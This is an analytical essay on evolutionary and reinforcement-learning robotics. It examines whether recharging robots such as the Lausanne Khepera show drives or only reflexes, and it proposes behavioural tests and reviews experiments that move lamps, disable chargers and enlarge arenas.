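Neighbouring points gave similar readings, but the pattern changed a great deal when the robot faced the other way. When it faced away from the light, the values changed in an orderly way with distance from the charging area. When it faced the light, the charging area stood out, with something like a gate in front of it where the robot usually came in. Floreano and Mondada compared this with cells in and near the rat's hippocampus, some of which fire when the rat is in a particular place and others when its head points in a particular direction. They called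 the similarity only functional, because the robot's unit was active to varying degrees across the whole arena rather than firing at just one spot.

This evidence for their claim that the robot had an internal map is weaker than it looks. Because they held the recurrent signals constant, each reading could depend only on what the sensors picked up at that point. The light is stronger near the tower, and the proximity sensors react near walls, so a unit connected to those sensors could easily show a pattern across the arena without storing any information about where things are. The robot's failure to reach the charging area in the dark also suggests that it had no map, although even a good map is of little use without visible landmarks.

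While the robot was driving, v_h4's activity rose as the battery ran down, but in the single readings it responded almost identically whether the battery was full or low. Floreano and Mondada concluded in 1996 that the unit had two functions, and that it monitored the battery only while the recurrent signals were uninterrupted. In their later review, they write that the network takes account of battery charge elsewhere in the network. In *Evolutionary Mobile Robotics*, Floreano describes a spatial representation that the network combined with battery information to determine exactly when to return home. These accounts may be compatible, but they leave it unclear which part of the network made the decision.

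Seth repeated the test with the light off and saw similar circling in the robots evolved with noise, but he drew different conclusions about the network. In his account, the robots used the light to find the charging area and acted on some internal state influenced by the remaining charge. This explains how they could return without needing a map. Robots evolved without noise in the same study also returned repeatedly, but they reacted almost entirely to walls.

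### What Floreano and Mondada concluded

Floreano and Mondada credit the robot with creating sub-goals in order to maximise its fitness: driving straight, locating the charger and getting back to it in time. They observed all of these behaviours, and the score rewarded none of them directly. Calling them the robot's goals is an inference, and a controller of this kind has no access to the score it was supposedly maximising.

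The robot also had no way to learn why an empty battery mattered. A rat that skips a meal gets hungrier and can learn from the experience. When this robot's battery reached zero, its trial ended, and the only effect was on which genomes the computer copied. The robot might still have evolved something that works like a goal, but we'd have to test that by changing the conditions and watching how it behaves. In their review, Floreano and Mondada put "goal" in quotation marks when they describe battery charging as something the robot had selected for itself.

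Floreano and Mondada were right, in a narrow sense, that the robot's behaviour went beyond stimulus and reaction. Its movements depended on recent events as well as current sensor readings, so a table of present stimuli and responses could not fully describe them. The researchers also explained the behaviour by an internal map, much as psychologists had done with rats nearly 50 years earlier. But a short memory can improve a fixed response without giving the robot a map or a goal, and their tests don't clearly show whether the robot had more than such a memory.

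Descriptions of what the robots evolved to do are also somewhat loose. Floreano writes that the behaviour emerged from an "attempt to maximize life duration", and the 1996 paper recommends treating a fitness measure as a general criterion of survival. But surviving longer raised a robot's actual score only when it used the extra time to drive.

Floreano and Mondada seem to have recognized the difference, because they suggested repeating the experiment without a fitness function and copying the robots that lived longest. That version would have selected for staying in operation, and a robot could have succeeded by parking on the black patch.

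## The case that recharging is a reflex

A robot can recharge regularly without responding to its battery at all. That possibility is the basis of the main argument for the reflex reading:

1. Some controllers recharge regularly although they have no memory, or receive a battery reading and make no use of it.
2. In the arena where they evolved, these controllers look much the same from outside as controllers that do track their energy.
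3. So regular recharging, by itself, is no evidence of a drive.

On this argument, some recharging robots may have a drive, but we can't tell from the recharging whether they do. This matters because the Lausanne robot's most impressive feature is its timing. A robot that keeps getting home just before its battery runs out seems to need a gauge, a clock or at least some memory of how long it has been away.

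### Homing without a memory or a clock

Lund and Hallam (1996), in *Sufficient Neurocontrollers can be Surprisingly Simple*, evolved controllers for the same model of robot, the Khepera, using a perceptron. This is a network that connects the sensors straight to the motors, with no hidden units in between. For each wheel it computes

wheel speed = f(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ + c)

where the s terms are the current sensor readings, the w terms are connection strengths, c is a constant, and f squeezes the total into the range of speeds the wheel can manage. Nothing in the formula refers to an earlier moment, so the same readings always produce the same movement. It is about as pure a reflex as a robot could have, yet it was enough for both exploration and homing.

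The network received no information about time and had no recurrent connections that could have kept track of it. Lund and Hallam explain that the robot could encode time by exploiting how it perceived the shape of its surroundings. This could work in principle because a robot that drives at a steady speed takes the same time to cross the same room. If it also turns through the same angle whenever it meets a wall, its path may settle into a circuit, and each lap will take about as long as the last. If the circuit passes through the robot's home, the robot will return there at regular intervals that depend on the room's size and shape.

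Lund and Hallam argue that once a robot shows that a very simple mechanism is sufficient for some behaviour, biologists have to redo some of the experiments from which they inferred a more complicated mechanism in animals.

Controllers without memory can also stay at a useful place once they have found it. *Evolutionary Robotics* (Meyer, Husbands and Harvey, 2008) describes an experiment by Stefano Nolfi in which a network with no hidden units explored an arena, avoided the walls and stayed close to a cylinder when it found one. From most positions, the robot's sensors could barely distinguish the cylinder from a wall. The robot overcame this through active perception, moving in ways that produced the readings it needed. It was scored on time spent near the cylinder, so it was doing something much like parking on a charger.

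These experiments support the first premise, but they show only what is sufficient for recharging. The Lausanne robot relied on its memory, even though a robot with a different controller could have recharged without memory.

### Two kinds of robot with the same network

Evaluating the second premise requires comparing controllers that track their energy with controllers that don't, on the same task. Seth's simulated version of the Lausanne experiment provides this comparison. All his robots had a battery input and differed only in how much randomness the simulation contained while they evolved.

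In the high-noise runs, the computer added random errors to the robot's sensor readings, position and turning. If the robot hit a wall, the computer placed it nearby with a large random change of direction and speed. Between trials, the computer also varied the size of the arena, the radius of the charging area, the angle over which the light sensors responded and the background levels of light and infrared. The low-noise runs had no variation between trials and very little within each trial.

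Both conditions eventually produced equally fit robots, although evolution was much slower with low noise. Seth selected six robots from each condition for closer study. In the normal arena, both groups repeatedly found the charging area, and their paths were not obviously different.

The low-noise robots drove in straight lines and turned at walls. The black patch covered less than 3% of the floor in the Lausanne arena, so not every turn would work. Selection presumably favoured turns that happened to bring the robot back to the corner before its 50 steps ran out. In a simulation where the walls were always the same distance apart, a robot could repeat such a route indefinitely. A slightly longer wall or a random bounce would have disrupted the route, which is probably why the high-noise robots evolved a different strategy. Seth speculates informally that heavy noise made wall-turning unworkable,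 so evolution could go directly to the more complex strategy.

Other evolved agents have reached the same result by different mechanisms. *Fundamental Vision-Based Navigation Algorithms* (2024) reports that neural networks evolved three distinct classes of algorithm for navigating by sight, each with its own rules and trade-offs.

Seth's comparison supports the conclusion for an arena that never changes. We can put the point as a ratio:

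P(regular recharging | the controller tracks energy) ÷ P(regular recharging | it does not)

The larger this ratio, the more strongly recharging suggests that the controller tracks energy. Suppose that, after evolution in a fixed arena, 95% of both kinds of controller recharge regularly. The ratio is then 1, and we can't tell which kind a robot has by watching it recharge. Now suppose the arena varies from trial to trial, and 95% of the energy-tracking controllers still recharge regularly but only 10% of the wall-turners do. The ratio rises to 9.5. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the third step of the argument needs a qualification. Regular recharging is very weak evidence of energy tracking in a predictable arena and somewhat better evidence in an unpredictable one. Even then, it is only evidence that the robot uses its battery reading, and a drive requires much more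 than that.

The Lausanne robot evolved in a real arena, with friction, sensor noise and lamps that burned out. Its recharging was therefore better evidence from the start than the low-noise robots' recharging.

### Removing the charger, the light and the walls

Seth then changed the arena for all twelve robots. He kept the noise low in these tests, so any difference between the two kinds of robot came from their controllers.

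Seth first removed the black paint and the recharging that went with it. The low-noise robots followed much the same paths as before. The high-noise robots drove towards where the charging area had been and stayed near it, moving about in what he describes as a search.

When Seth put the charging area back and removed the light, the low-noise robots again carried on as usual. The high-noise robots set off in fairly straight lines and soon began to circle, as the Lausanne robot had done in the dark. All six robots of each kind behaved consistently in these tests. A real Khepera running high-noise controllers also searched and circled when Seth made the same changes to a physical arena.

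For the last test, he took one robot of each kind and removed the walls, so that the charging area became a complete circle around the light. The low-noise robot reached it just once in the whole series of trials. It could turn only at a wall, so it presumably got there because it happened to be pointing the right way. The high-noise robot reached the charging area considerably more often and sometimes returned more than once. It still did worse than it had with walls, so it must have been relying on them to some extent. Because he used only one robot of each kind, this test shows less about the two groups than the earlier tests do.

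The high-noise and low-noise controllers also performed differently on real robots. Seth ran high-noise controllers on a Khepera in a makeshift arena with wooden walls and a torch at one corner. The robot very occasionally hit a wall, but it usually recovered and reached the charging area when it needed to. The low-noise controllers did not work effectively on real robots. A route that depends on exact distances and angles is unlikely to work when wheels slip and sensors are uneven.

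So the second premise is true only while the arena stays as it was during evolution. The two kinds of controller behave alike in normal conditions, but an observer can tell them apart by moving things around in the arena, without inspecting the network.

### Do the robots sense their own energy?

The first of the five tests is whether a robot senses its own energy. Seth checked this on the network without a moving robot. He kept the proximity sensors silent, fed the battery input a brief "empty" signal, and recorded how the hidden and motor units responded. He also tried brief signals to the light, floor and proximity inputs.

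A significantly larger share of hidden units responded to the battery signal in the high-noise robots than in the low-noise ones, and the same was true of light. The low-noise robots' hidden units appeared to depend more on the proximity sensors, but the difference was not statistically significant. Recordings made while the robots drove fit this pattern, since only the high-noise robots had hidden units that were active when no wall was near.

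The low-noise robots therefore fail the first test. Their paths stayed much the same when they could no longer recharge, so they seem to have made little use of their battery gauge. The controllers in *Evolving Symbolic Controllers* also received their charge level, but most of those that drove the robot directly seemed just to stay near the charger and enter it at random.

The high-noise robots probably pass this test. In the dark, where their light sensors had nothing to detect, they changed from driving fairly straight to circling. Something inside the controller must have changed, and the falling battery reading is the most likely cause. But the robots also had recurrent connections, which could in principle have worked as a timer.

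There is stronger evidence that the Lausanne robot sensed its energy level, because Floreano and Mondada varied its starting charge directly. Lund and Hallam's perceptron could have timed its return using the shape of the arena, so its homing is no reason to think it sensed energy.

These results limit the argument from simpler mechanisms. The claim that recharging robots don't respond to their energy level is right about the low-noise robots but, as far as we can tell, wrong about the high-noise ones. Whether recharging is a reflex depends on the mechanism that produces it, so experimenters have to test each robot.

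### Is a response to the battery still a reflex?

A robot that passes the first test may still be working by reflex, with the battery reading as one of the inputs. Consider a controller with two rules:

- While the battery is high, drive straight and turn away from walls and bright light.
- While the battery is low, turn until the light is ahead, then drive straight, turning away from walls.

Nobody has shown that the high-noise robots follow these rules, but the rules predict most of what they did. In the normal arena, a robot following them would wander until its battery ran low and then drive to the lamp. In the dark, it would drive straight at first, then circle once its battery was low, because the light would never appear ahead. Without walls, it could still turn towards the lamp and reach the charging area.

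The rules also produce behavior that looks like a search. Suppose the charger is missing from the corner when the robot arrives with a low battery. The robot comes close to a wall and turns away, so the lamp is no longer ahead. It then turns back and approaches the lamp again, repeating this until its battery runs out. The controller contains nothing that represents a charger and nothing that changes when recharging fails, though someone watching might well conclude that the robot has noticed the charger is missing.

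Another reason for caution about the searching is that when Seth removed the charging area, he took away the black floor as well as the energy. The high-noise robots' hidden units responded to the floor sensor, so the missing colour could have affected their movements directly. The third test requires a charger that supplies no energy but still has its cues in place, so this was not a clean version of it.

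The high-noise robots could still be acting by reflex despite their short memory, because recent sensor readings can serve as extra inputs to a fixed response. A thermostat that waited two minutes before switching on the boiler would have a memory, but it would be no closer to having a goal.

To match the rats in the salt experiment, a robot would have to use a cue it had only just learned. Evolved robots can learn what a light means during their own runs. *Evolving Symbolic Controllers* describes an experiment by Tuci, Harvey and Quinn in which a robot had to learn on its first run whether to approach or avoid a light, and act accordingly on later runs. If an experimenter added a battery to a task like this, a robot with a full battery could learn which of two lamps marked the charger. The test would be whether it went to the right lamp the first time its battery ran low.

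Neither Seth's robots nor the Lausanne robot had to learn this, because the lamp always stood over the charger while they evolved. A reflex with battery level as an input explains their behaviour as well as a simple drive does.

### Should we prefer the simplest explanation?

When two explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simpler one. In the study of animal behaviour, a version of this principle is known as Morgan's canon, after the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan. He wrote in his 1894 textbook, quoted in *A game played by tandem-running ants* (2025), that we should never interpret an animal's activity in terms of higher psychological processes if we can fairly interpret it in terms of lower ones.

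Morgan was reacting to George Romanes, who studied animal minds by imagining what he himself would do in the animal's situation. *Position* (2026), a paper on the behavioural testing of complex systems, recounts that Jacques Loeb later went further than Morgan and argued that animals are essentially automatons driven by stimuli. Morgan's caution seems justified with robots. Anyone who says a circling robot is trying to find the light is using Romanes's method, and the two rules above show how easily that method can go wrong.

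Applying the canon can also lead to the wrong explanation. Someone who had watched Seth's twelve robots only in the normal arena could explain how each one kept finding the charger by its driving straight and turning at walls. Following the canon, they would favour that explanation for all twelve robots, but it would be correct for only six.

A simple explanation need not correspond to simple machinery. Both kinds of robot had the same number of units and connections, and the fitness function did not reward using fewer of them. When the simulation was noisy, the more complex behaviour also evolved faster. So simplicity is a poor guide to what selection has produced unless we know how predictable the surroundings were.

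Researchers can also miss a drive that a robot has. The primatologist Frans de Waal warned against treating a lack of evidence for an ability as evidence that an animal lacks it. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) makes a similar argument about machines and calls for experiments that neither overstate nor understate what machines can do. If a reflex would work just as well as a drive in the test arena, a robot's failure to show a drive there is weak evidence that it lacks one.

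The simple and complex explanations also may not be distinct. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) reports that psychologists have tried to explain apparently causal learning in animals by association alone, but have often had to revise their theories so much that it is unclear whether the results are still associative. Several researchers now think the grounds for separating associative from cognitive explanations are too weak. The reflex reading of a robot has the same problem, because a sceptic can account for anything the robot does by adding another input, another condition or a longer memory, and still call the result a reflex.

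The simplest explanation is still a sensible place to start, provided that whoever proposes it predicts what the robot will do in an altered arena. If the two rules above explain the behavior, a robot with a low battery will follow the lamp even when the charger is somewhere else. Experimenters also need Morgan's canon less with a robot than with an animal, because they can record every unit in the network and cut any connection.

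## What happens when the arena changes

When Floreano moved the Lausanne robot's lamp to a corner without a charger, the robot drove to the lamp and ran out of charge there. When evolution continued with the lamp in its new place, a robot that performed as well as the original appeared within about 20 generations. People could draw opposite conclusions about whether these machines can adapt, depending on whether they cite the stranded robot or its descendants.

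The word "adaptation" covers at least three different things here:

- Transfer: an experimenter puts a finished controller in new surroundings and changes nothing inside it.
- Learning within a run: the controller's connections change while the robot drives, so what happens early on can affect what it does later.
- Re-evolution: the computer goes on scoring, copying and mutating controllers in the new surroundings, so the robots that cope are not the ones that failed.

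Floreano and Mondada similarly separate generalisation by an individual, which depends on what its network has encoded, from generalisation by a population, which depends on how varied its members are. For example, a population of insects can become resistant to a pesticide although no insect learns anything and most of the early ones die. Only transfer and learning within a run can show what an individual robot pursues.

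### A dead charger and a moved lamp

The third of the five tests is whether a robot notices that charging no longer restores energy. Floreano tested this by switching off the recharging but leaving the lamp and the black floor in place. The robot started in the middle of the arena with its battery almost empty. It drove to the black patch and stayed there, moving all over it, until its charge ran out.

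A reflex would produce exactly this behaviour, but it's hard to see what a robot with a survival goal should have done instead. The arena had no other charger, and the robot couldn't save energy by keeping still, because the simulated battery drained at the same rate whether or not the wheels turned. Staying at the only place that had ever supplied energy was arguably its best chance.

The robot could have raised its fitness slightly by driving back into the open. With five steps left, at the 0.6 points per step assumed earlier, it would have gained 5 × 0.6 / 150 = 0.02. But selection had no opportunity to favour this. During evolution the battery refilled the instant a robot touched the black floor, so no ancestor had ever stood there with a battery that stayed low. The robot's response to a low battery on the black floor was a by-product of connections that selection had shaped for other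 situations.

The robot behaved differently on a dead charger than on a working one, which it normally left at once. The two-rule controller described earlier would do the same, so this difference doesn't show that the robot noticed the fault.

In the moved-lamp test, Floreano put the lamp over a different corner and left the working charger where it was. The robot headed for the lamp and stayed in that area until its energy ran out. It made wider loops than it had on the dead charger, which Floreano thinks is probably because it was actively looking for the black surface. The floor sensor must have made some difference, since the new corner lacked the black patch. But a network that turns the robot more tightly over black floor than over grey would also produce wider loops, without the robot looking for anything.

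This result shows that the robot was following the lamp, and it counts against the idea that the robot had a map recording the charger's position independently of the lamp. It is less informative about the second of the five tests, whether the robot can find other means when the usual route fails. The lamp was the only landmark that could guide the robot to the charger, and the floor sensor could detect the small black patch only from directly above. The robot normally reached the lamp with almost no charge left, so it could hardly have searched the other corners. A robot with a survival goal and the same sensors would probably have run out of charge there too.

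A fairer experiment would evolve the robot with two working chargers, each with its own lamp, and then disable one. The robot would need enough charge to reach the second charger after trying the first. If it moved on to the second, it would pass a simple version of both tests. However, if dead chargers had been common during evolution, a fixed rule for leaving a lamp where the robot gets no charge could produce the same result.

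### Four kinds of controller in a simulated arena

In *Evolving Symbolic Controllers*, Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag placed the charger at random, so the robot could not rely on a fixed route. They also made recharging slow. The simulated robot's battery lasted 285 steps, and a full recharge took 100 steps on the charging area, where the robot earned no points. The robot had no floor sensor to detect the charging area.

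The researchers compared four controller architectures, each with a small recurrent network. In two, the network drove the robot directly. In the other two, called supervisors, it selected at each step one of four previously evolved behaviours: avoiding obstacles, following light, sweeping the area and stopping. After ten evolutionary runs for each architecture, they put the best controllers in an arena three times larger.

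| Architecture | What the network chooses | Average best score in the original arena | Initial loss in the larger arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Controller | Wheel speeds | 6,044 | A few per cent |
| Symbolic Controller | Forward, left or right, and how far or fast | 5,902 | About 10% |
| Classical Supervisor | A behaviour built from classical controllers | 5,845 | More than 20% |
| Symbolic Supervisor | A behaviour built from symbolic controllers | 6,442 | About 12.5% |

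The Symbolic Supervisors looked most like robots managing their energy. They explored until their charge was dangerously low, went to the light, and stayed until the battery was nearly full. A score above 6,400 meant a robot could have continued like this indefinitely. The robots rarely used the light-following behaviour, which was slow. They turned using the stop behaviour, which was actually a fast spin on the spot, and then drove to the light using obstacle avoidance. This is close to what the two-rule controller does, so very good energy management may need little more than a reflex with a battery reading as one input.

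Most of the direct controllers stayed near the charger, so the larger arena hardly affected them. The supervisors explored the extra space and failed to turn back in time to recharge.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a robot turns for home when it has 60 steps of charge left, and the farthest point of its arena is 50 steps from the charger, so it always gets back. If the arena's area triples, distances grow by a factor of √3 (about 1.7), which puts the farthest point 87 steps away. A robot that still turns back at 60 will sometimes run out on the way, while one that took account of its distance from the charger would turn back earlier. The size of the loss is a poor measure of how flexible a robot is, because the controllers that lost least were mostly the ones that had never needed to plan a return.

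Obstacles gave a clearer result. When Godzik and colleagues added them to the arena, which originally had none, no controller of any kind could reach the charger if an obstacle was in the way. The charger still worked, and the supervisors had a behaviour for avoiding obstacles. But getting around an obstacle often requires moving away from the light for a while, and a robot that keeps turning back towards the light may never get past. Controllers that evolved with obstacles present did almost as well as the originals, so these networks could handle the task. That makes this result the best evidence that recharging robots fail the second test.

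Finally, the researchers halved the charging rate, which they found had exactly the same effect as doubling the rate of energy use. The Symbolic Supervisors coped best, staying on the charging area until the battery was full. Most Classical Supervisors failed to reach the charging area. The direct controllers never stopped there. The Symbolic Controllers survived for more than one round in half the trials, but all the Classical Controllers failed. The paper's last sentence on this experiment credits the Symbolic Controllers with learning to recharge fully, but the reported results support that claim for the Symbolic Supervisors instead.

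The Symbolic Supervisors could have succeeded without detecting a change in the charger, because a rule to stay until the gauge is nearly full works at any charging rate above zero. On a dead charger, the same rule would keep the robot there until its battery was empty, as happened in Lausanne. Godzik and colleagues didn't try that, so their experiment covers only an easier version of the third test.

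### Letting evolution continue

After the moved-lamp test, Floreano evolved the whole population from generation 240 for another 80 generations, in separate runs with the lamp over each of the other three corners. Performance fell at first, but not dramatically, probably because some controllers that had been mediocre in the original arena suited the new one better. Even the slowest runs took only 20 generations to produce a robot as good as the best of generation 240.

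The best robots recovered fastest when the lamp stood in the corner opposite the charger. Floreano suggests that changing a few connections could reverse the robot's internal map, whereas the other two corners required changing more. In their later review, Floreano and Mondada describe the same changes as rotations of the mapping from sensors to actions. That description is easier to defend, because a robot without a map could switch from driving towards a lamp to driving away from it.

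Floreano then returned one of the re-evolved populations to the original arena. The best robots did well almost immediately, which he takes as evidence that the population had kept what it needed for the old arrangement. But the average score did not rise over 30 more generations. He attributes this to a lack of variety in the population, since selection can work only with the differences that remain.

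The same problem may explain why the supervisors failed to recover fully in the larger simulated arena. With further evolution there, the Classical Controllers regained their original scores in 100 generations and the Symbolic Controllers in 150. The Symbolic Supervisors regained only half of what they had lost, and the Classical Supervisors never recovered. Yet Symbolic Supervisors that Godzik and colleagues evolved from a random start in the large arena easily reached 6,400. The surviving supervisors may have become too similar for selection to produce a better strategy, although the researchers call the failure surprising.

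The physical robot had much more trouble with obstacles than with a moved lamp. Floreano and Mondada used small round obstacles made of the same material as the walls. When these were present from the beginning, the robot never evolved to reach the charger regularly. They then added the obstacles only after the robot had evolved to find the charger. This run lasted almost 1,000 hours, about four times as long as the original experiment, and even the best robots could reach the charger from only a very few starting positions.

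We learn little from this about what an individual robot wants. Selection favoured other controllers under the same fitness function; the robot that went to the wrong corner did not discover its mistake. Quick re-evolution shows that the new connection strengths were close to the old ones, and that the population was still varied enough to reach them.

### Connections that change during a run

Floreano and Mondada thought that robots able to learn during their runs might overcome the trouble with obstacles. Urzelai and Floreano (2001) tested a related idea in *Evolution of Adaptive Synapses*, where a synapse is a connection between two units of the robot's network. Each robot's genome specified rules for changing the strengths of these connections while the robot moved, rather than the strengths themselves. Every robot began with small random strengths and updated them ten times a second,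 with no reward or other signal of how well it was doing.

The simplest of the four available rules comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb, and strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active:

new strength = w + η × (1 − w) × x × y

where w is the current strength, x and y are the activities of the two units, and η (eta) is a learning rate set by the genome. If w is 0.2, x is 0.9, y is 0.8 and η is 0.6, the new strength is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.72, or about 0.55. The factor (1 − w) keeps the strength from exceeding 1. The other three rules can also weaken a connection, for example when one unit is active and the other is not.

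The robot had to visit one end of an arena to switch on a lamp at the other end, then go to the lamp and stay under it. It earned points only for time spent under the lamp while it was on. It did not have to recharge or manage a battery.

Urzelai and Floreano compared the adaptive robots with robots whose connection strengths were fixed by evolution. When they put the switch, the lamp and the robot in random new positions, the adaptive robots lost about 25% of their score and the fixed ones about 65%. The fixed robots had relied on looping paths that suited the size and layout of the original arena, much like the wall-turning robots in Seth's simulation. Urzelai and Floreano also tested darker walls, which the proximity sensors detected only at shorter range. None of the fixed robots could complete the task with these walls, but the adaptive robots still could.

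The changing connections were essential to this. One adaptive robot could no longer complete the task when the researchers froze its connections, whether at small random strengths, at maximum strength, or at their average strengths from a normal run. Even so, Urzelai and Floreano avoid the word "learning" because they have no evidence that the robots gained new knowledge or skills. For instance, the robot's attraction to the switch developed early in a run and disappeared once the lamp was on.

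They also describe what happens if someone turns the lamp off while the robot is underneath it. The robot turns on the spot, which would be a good way to find a light that was still on somewhere, but it doesn't go back to the switch it used a few seconds earlier. It had never had to do the task twice during its evolution. This resembles the dead-charger test, except that here the robot could have fixed the problem. Changing connections therefore made the robot better at varying its route, but didn't enable it to repeat an earlier step when the result of that step disappeared.

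A recharging robot with adaptive connections might do better, since it would have to return to its charger several times in each run. But it might do no better than the lamp-switching robot on a fault its ancestors never encountered.

### Learned recharging on unfamiliar maps

With a good deal of help, larger networks trained by reinforcement learning can handle recharging in places they have never seen. In *Learning to Recharge*, Theile, Bayerlein and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drones to photograph target areas too large to cover on one charge. A drone earned 0.01 points for each newly covered square and lost 0.02 at every step, so recharging itself earned nothing. After training, the researchers tested the drones on new maps without further learning.

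Drones trained on ten maps completed 99% of missions on an easy new map and 35% on a hard one divided by a long barrier. Drones trained only on a suburban map completed about 25% of missions on the easy map and almost none on the hard one. In another test, the researchers added a second entrance to a walled area on a familiar map. Drones trained only on that map never used the new entrance, although it offered a shorter route, but those trained on ten maps sometimes did.

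These figures overstate what the drones had learned about energy. The drones received a map with every landing zone marked, so they didn't have to search for a charger. A rule written by the researchers also blocked any move that would leave a drone unable to get back:

distance from the next square to the nearest landing zone ≤ steps of charge left − 1

A drone with 12 steps of charge left, for example, could not enter a square more than 11 steps from a charger. A failed mission therefore meant the drone had run out of time, not energy.

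Theile and colleagues also trained drones without this rule, penalising them for crashes, including running out of charge in the air. With no restrictions on their moves, none of the three drones learned to recharge. Two never took off, and the other covered as much as it could on one charge and didn't come back. When a weaker rule blocked only impossible moves and no-fly zones, the drones did learn to manage their batteries, completing 90 to 95% of missions and crashing in the rest. But the tests on new maps used only drones with the full rule, so they don't show whether learned battery management would have transferred.

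Even a superficial change could make drones fail missions. *Equivariant Ensembles and Regularization for Reinforcement Learning in Map-based Path Planning* (2024) used the same kind of drone task and safety rule. Ordinary trained drones completed every mission on their ten training maps but only 58% when the researchers rotated those maps by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Rotating a map doesn't change any distances or the chargers' positions relative to everything else. The researchers built this symmetry into other drones by having them average their decisions over all four orientations, so rotation did not affect them.

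Tests of this kind from 2025 and 2026 seem to be rare, although engineers now apply reinforcement learning to many charging problems. *Few-Shot Learning for Dynamic Operations of Automated Electric Taxi Fleets* (2026) used unfamiliar layouts of charging stations, but reported performance over 1,000 rounds of further training on them, so it measured relearning rather than transfer. *Reinforcement Learning for AMR Charging Decisions* (2025) studied warehouse robots and found that designs with more built-in guidance learned more stably but had less potential to generalise. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Energy-Aware Coverage Path Planning for Precision Agriculture* (2026) gave the robot a map of its charging stations and penalised it whenever it lacked the energy to reach one, so staying within reach was part of its assigned task.

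*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes, as future work, an experiment closer to the question here. Simulated predators and prey would have an energy level that affected how well they could act, and food would restore energy without earning direct reward. Experimenters would then switch off energy's effect on the agents' actions. They would also compare food that stays still with prey that runs away, because an agent might follow moving prey for reasons unrelated to energy.

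### Results on the second and third tests

The table below covers varying the means (test 2) and noticing that charging no longer works (test 3).

| Change | Result | What it says about the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Charger disabled, lamp and black floor left in place (Lausanne robot) | Stayed on the charger until its battery was empty | Test 3: no sign that it noticed, but it had no other source to try |
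| Lamp moved away from the charger (Lausanne robot) | Went to the lamp and circled widely until its battery was empty | Test 2: not passed, though it had no other landmark and little time to search |
| Lamp moved, then further evolution (Lausanne population) | An equally good robot within about 20 generations | Neither test: the controllers changed between trials |
| Obstacles added (simulated robots) | No controller reached the charger past an obstacle | Test 2: failed, although similar controllers could evolve to do it |
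| Arena three times larger (simulated robots) | Losses from a few per cent to more than 20% | Test 2: little, since loitering near the charger protected the score |
| Charging at half speed (simulated robots) | Symbolic Supervisors stayed until full; most others did badly | Test 3: little, since a rule to wait for a full battery is enough |
| Switch and lamp moved (adaptive robots, no battery) | Lost about 25%, against 65% with fixed connections | Test 2: changing connections help with a comparable task |
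| Lamp turned off after the robot reached it (adaptive robots, no battery) | Turned on the spot and did not return to the switch | Test 3: failed the nearest equivalent |
| New maps (simulated drones) | Completed 99% of missions on an easy map and 35% on a hard one | Test 2: partly passed, with chargers marked and a rule that ensured a timely return |

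## Whether energy is wanted as a means or for its own sake

Moving a lamp or disabling a charger tests how a robot gets energy, but not whether it seeks energy to do its job or for its own sake. Testing that requires a situation in which charging would make the robot do its job worse.

### When a robot should let its battery run flat

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step it works and nothing while it travels to its charger. It has enough charge for 5 more steps, and the charger is 5 steps away. Charging is instant, and a full battery lasts 50 steps. The job ends in H steps, after which the robot can't earn any more points.

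If the robot ignores the charger, it works for 5 steps, earns 5 points and stops. If it goes to charge, it loses 5 steps to travel and then works for the rest of the job, or for 50 steps if the job lasts longer than the battery. Charging therefore pays only if

H − 5 > 5

so the job must have more than 10 steps left.

| Steps left in the job | Points if it works on | Points if it charges | Better choice |
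|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 3 | Work on and run flat |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | No difference |
| 20 | 5 | 15 | Charge |
| 60 | 5 | 50 | Charge |

A robot that wants energy only as a means to points should let its battery run out with 8 steps left but go to the charger with 60 left, even if its battery reading and distance from the charger are the same. This is a numerical version of the fourth of the five tests, which checks whether a robot still charges when charging no longer serves its task.

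Many jobs have no fixed end, but points may still be worth more now than later. Reinforcement learning usually handles this with a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1: a point earned one step later counts for γ as much. Suppose a single visit to the charger would let the robot work indefinitely. Then

value of working on = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ = (1 − γ⁵) / (1 − γ)

value of charging = γ⁵ + γ⁶ + γ⁷ + … = γ⁵ / (1 − γ)

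Charging is better when γ⁵ is more than 1/2, meaning γ is above about 0.87. If γ is 0.9, charging is worth 5.9 and continuing to work is worth 4.1. If γ is 0.8, charging is worth only 1.6 and continuing to work is worth 3.4, so the robot should let itself run down even though one short trip would keep it going forever. The example also overstates the value of charging, because a real robot would have to make the trip repeatedly.

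Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, worked out a fuller version of this problem under the heading "Suicide or live forever?" In their model, charging takes time and the robot travels between a charger and a work site. It should stop working either when it has just enough energy to get back to the charger or when it has none. They simulated an office robot with a journey of about 85 seconds each way. They calculated that it should run flat if work loses more than about 0.21% of its value with each second of delay, and the simulation results were close to this. At that rate, work loses half its value every five and a half minutes, as it might on a rescue mission.

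The same model predicts that a robot that wants energy only as a means will often leave the charger early, which is a less drastic sign. With much milder discounting and repeated shifts of work, the simulated robot earned most when it charged for 1,170 seconds at a time, less than a quarter of the time needed to fill an empty battery. A robot that valued a full charge for its own sake would have stayed longer.

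Wawerla and Vaughan chose the robot's charging rules, so the robot did not learn or evolve to treat energy as a means. In their simulation, the result on the fourth test is the one expected of a robot that cares only about its work. They explicitly describe their robot this way, saying that it and its owner want the reward from the job and don't care how long the robot lasts. They call this a key difference between the purposes of robots and those of animals.

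### A test that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment seems to have applied the fourth test to a robot that evolved or learned to recharge. The later studies of Kheperas, simulated robots and drones changed the charger, the arena or the map, but kept the robots' task the same.

The Lausanne robot came closest to facing the test, by accident. The computer ended every trial after 150 steps, so a robot that wanted charge only for its score should have skipped its last visit to the charger when the limit was near. But none of the network's 12 inputs gave the time remaining, and a network with a short memory probably could not count to 150. Selection would also have favoured such a robot only weakly. In the example with 8 steps left, letting the battery run flat gains 2 working steps. At 0.6 points a step, that would have raised a Lausanne robot's fitness by 2 × 0.6 / 150, or 0.008.

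A better experiment would give a learning robot a countdown to the end of its job and train it on jobs of many lengths. The experimenter would exclude from training every case in which the battery was low and the job nearly over, then test the robot on those cases. If the robot kept working until its battery ran out instead of recharging, it would have combined what it knew about charge, time and points in a new way. That would be fairly strong evidence that it treated energy as a means.

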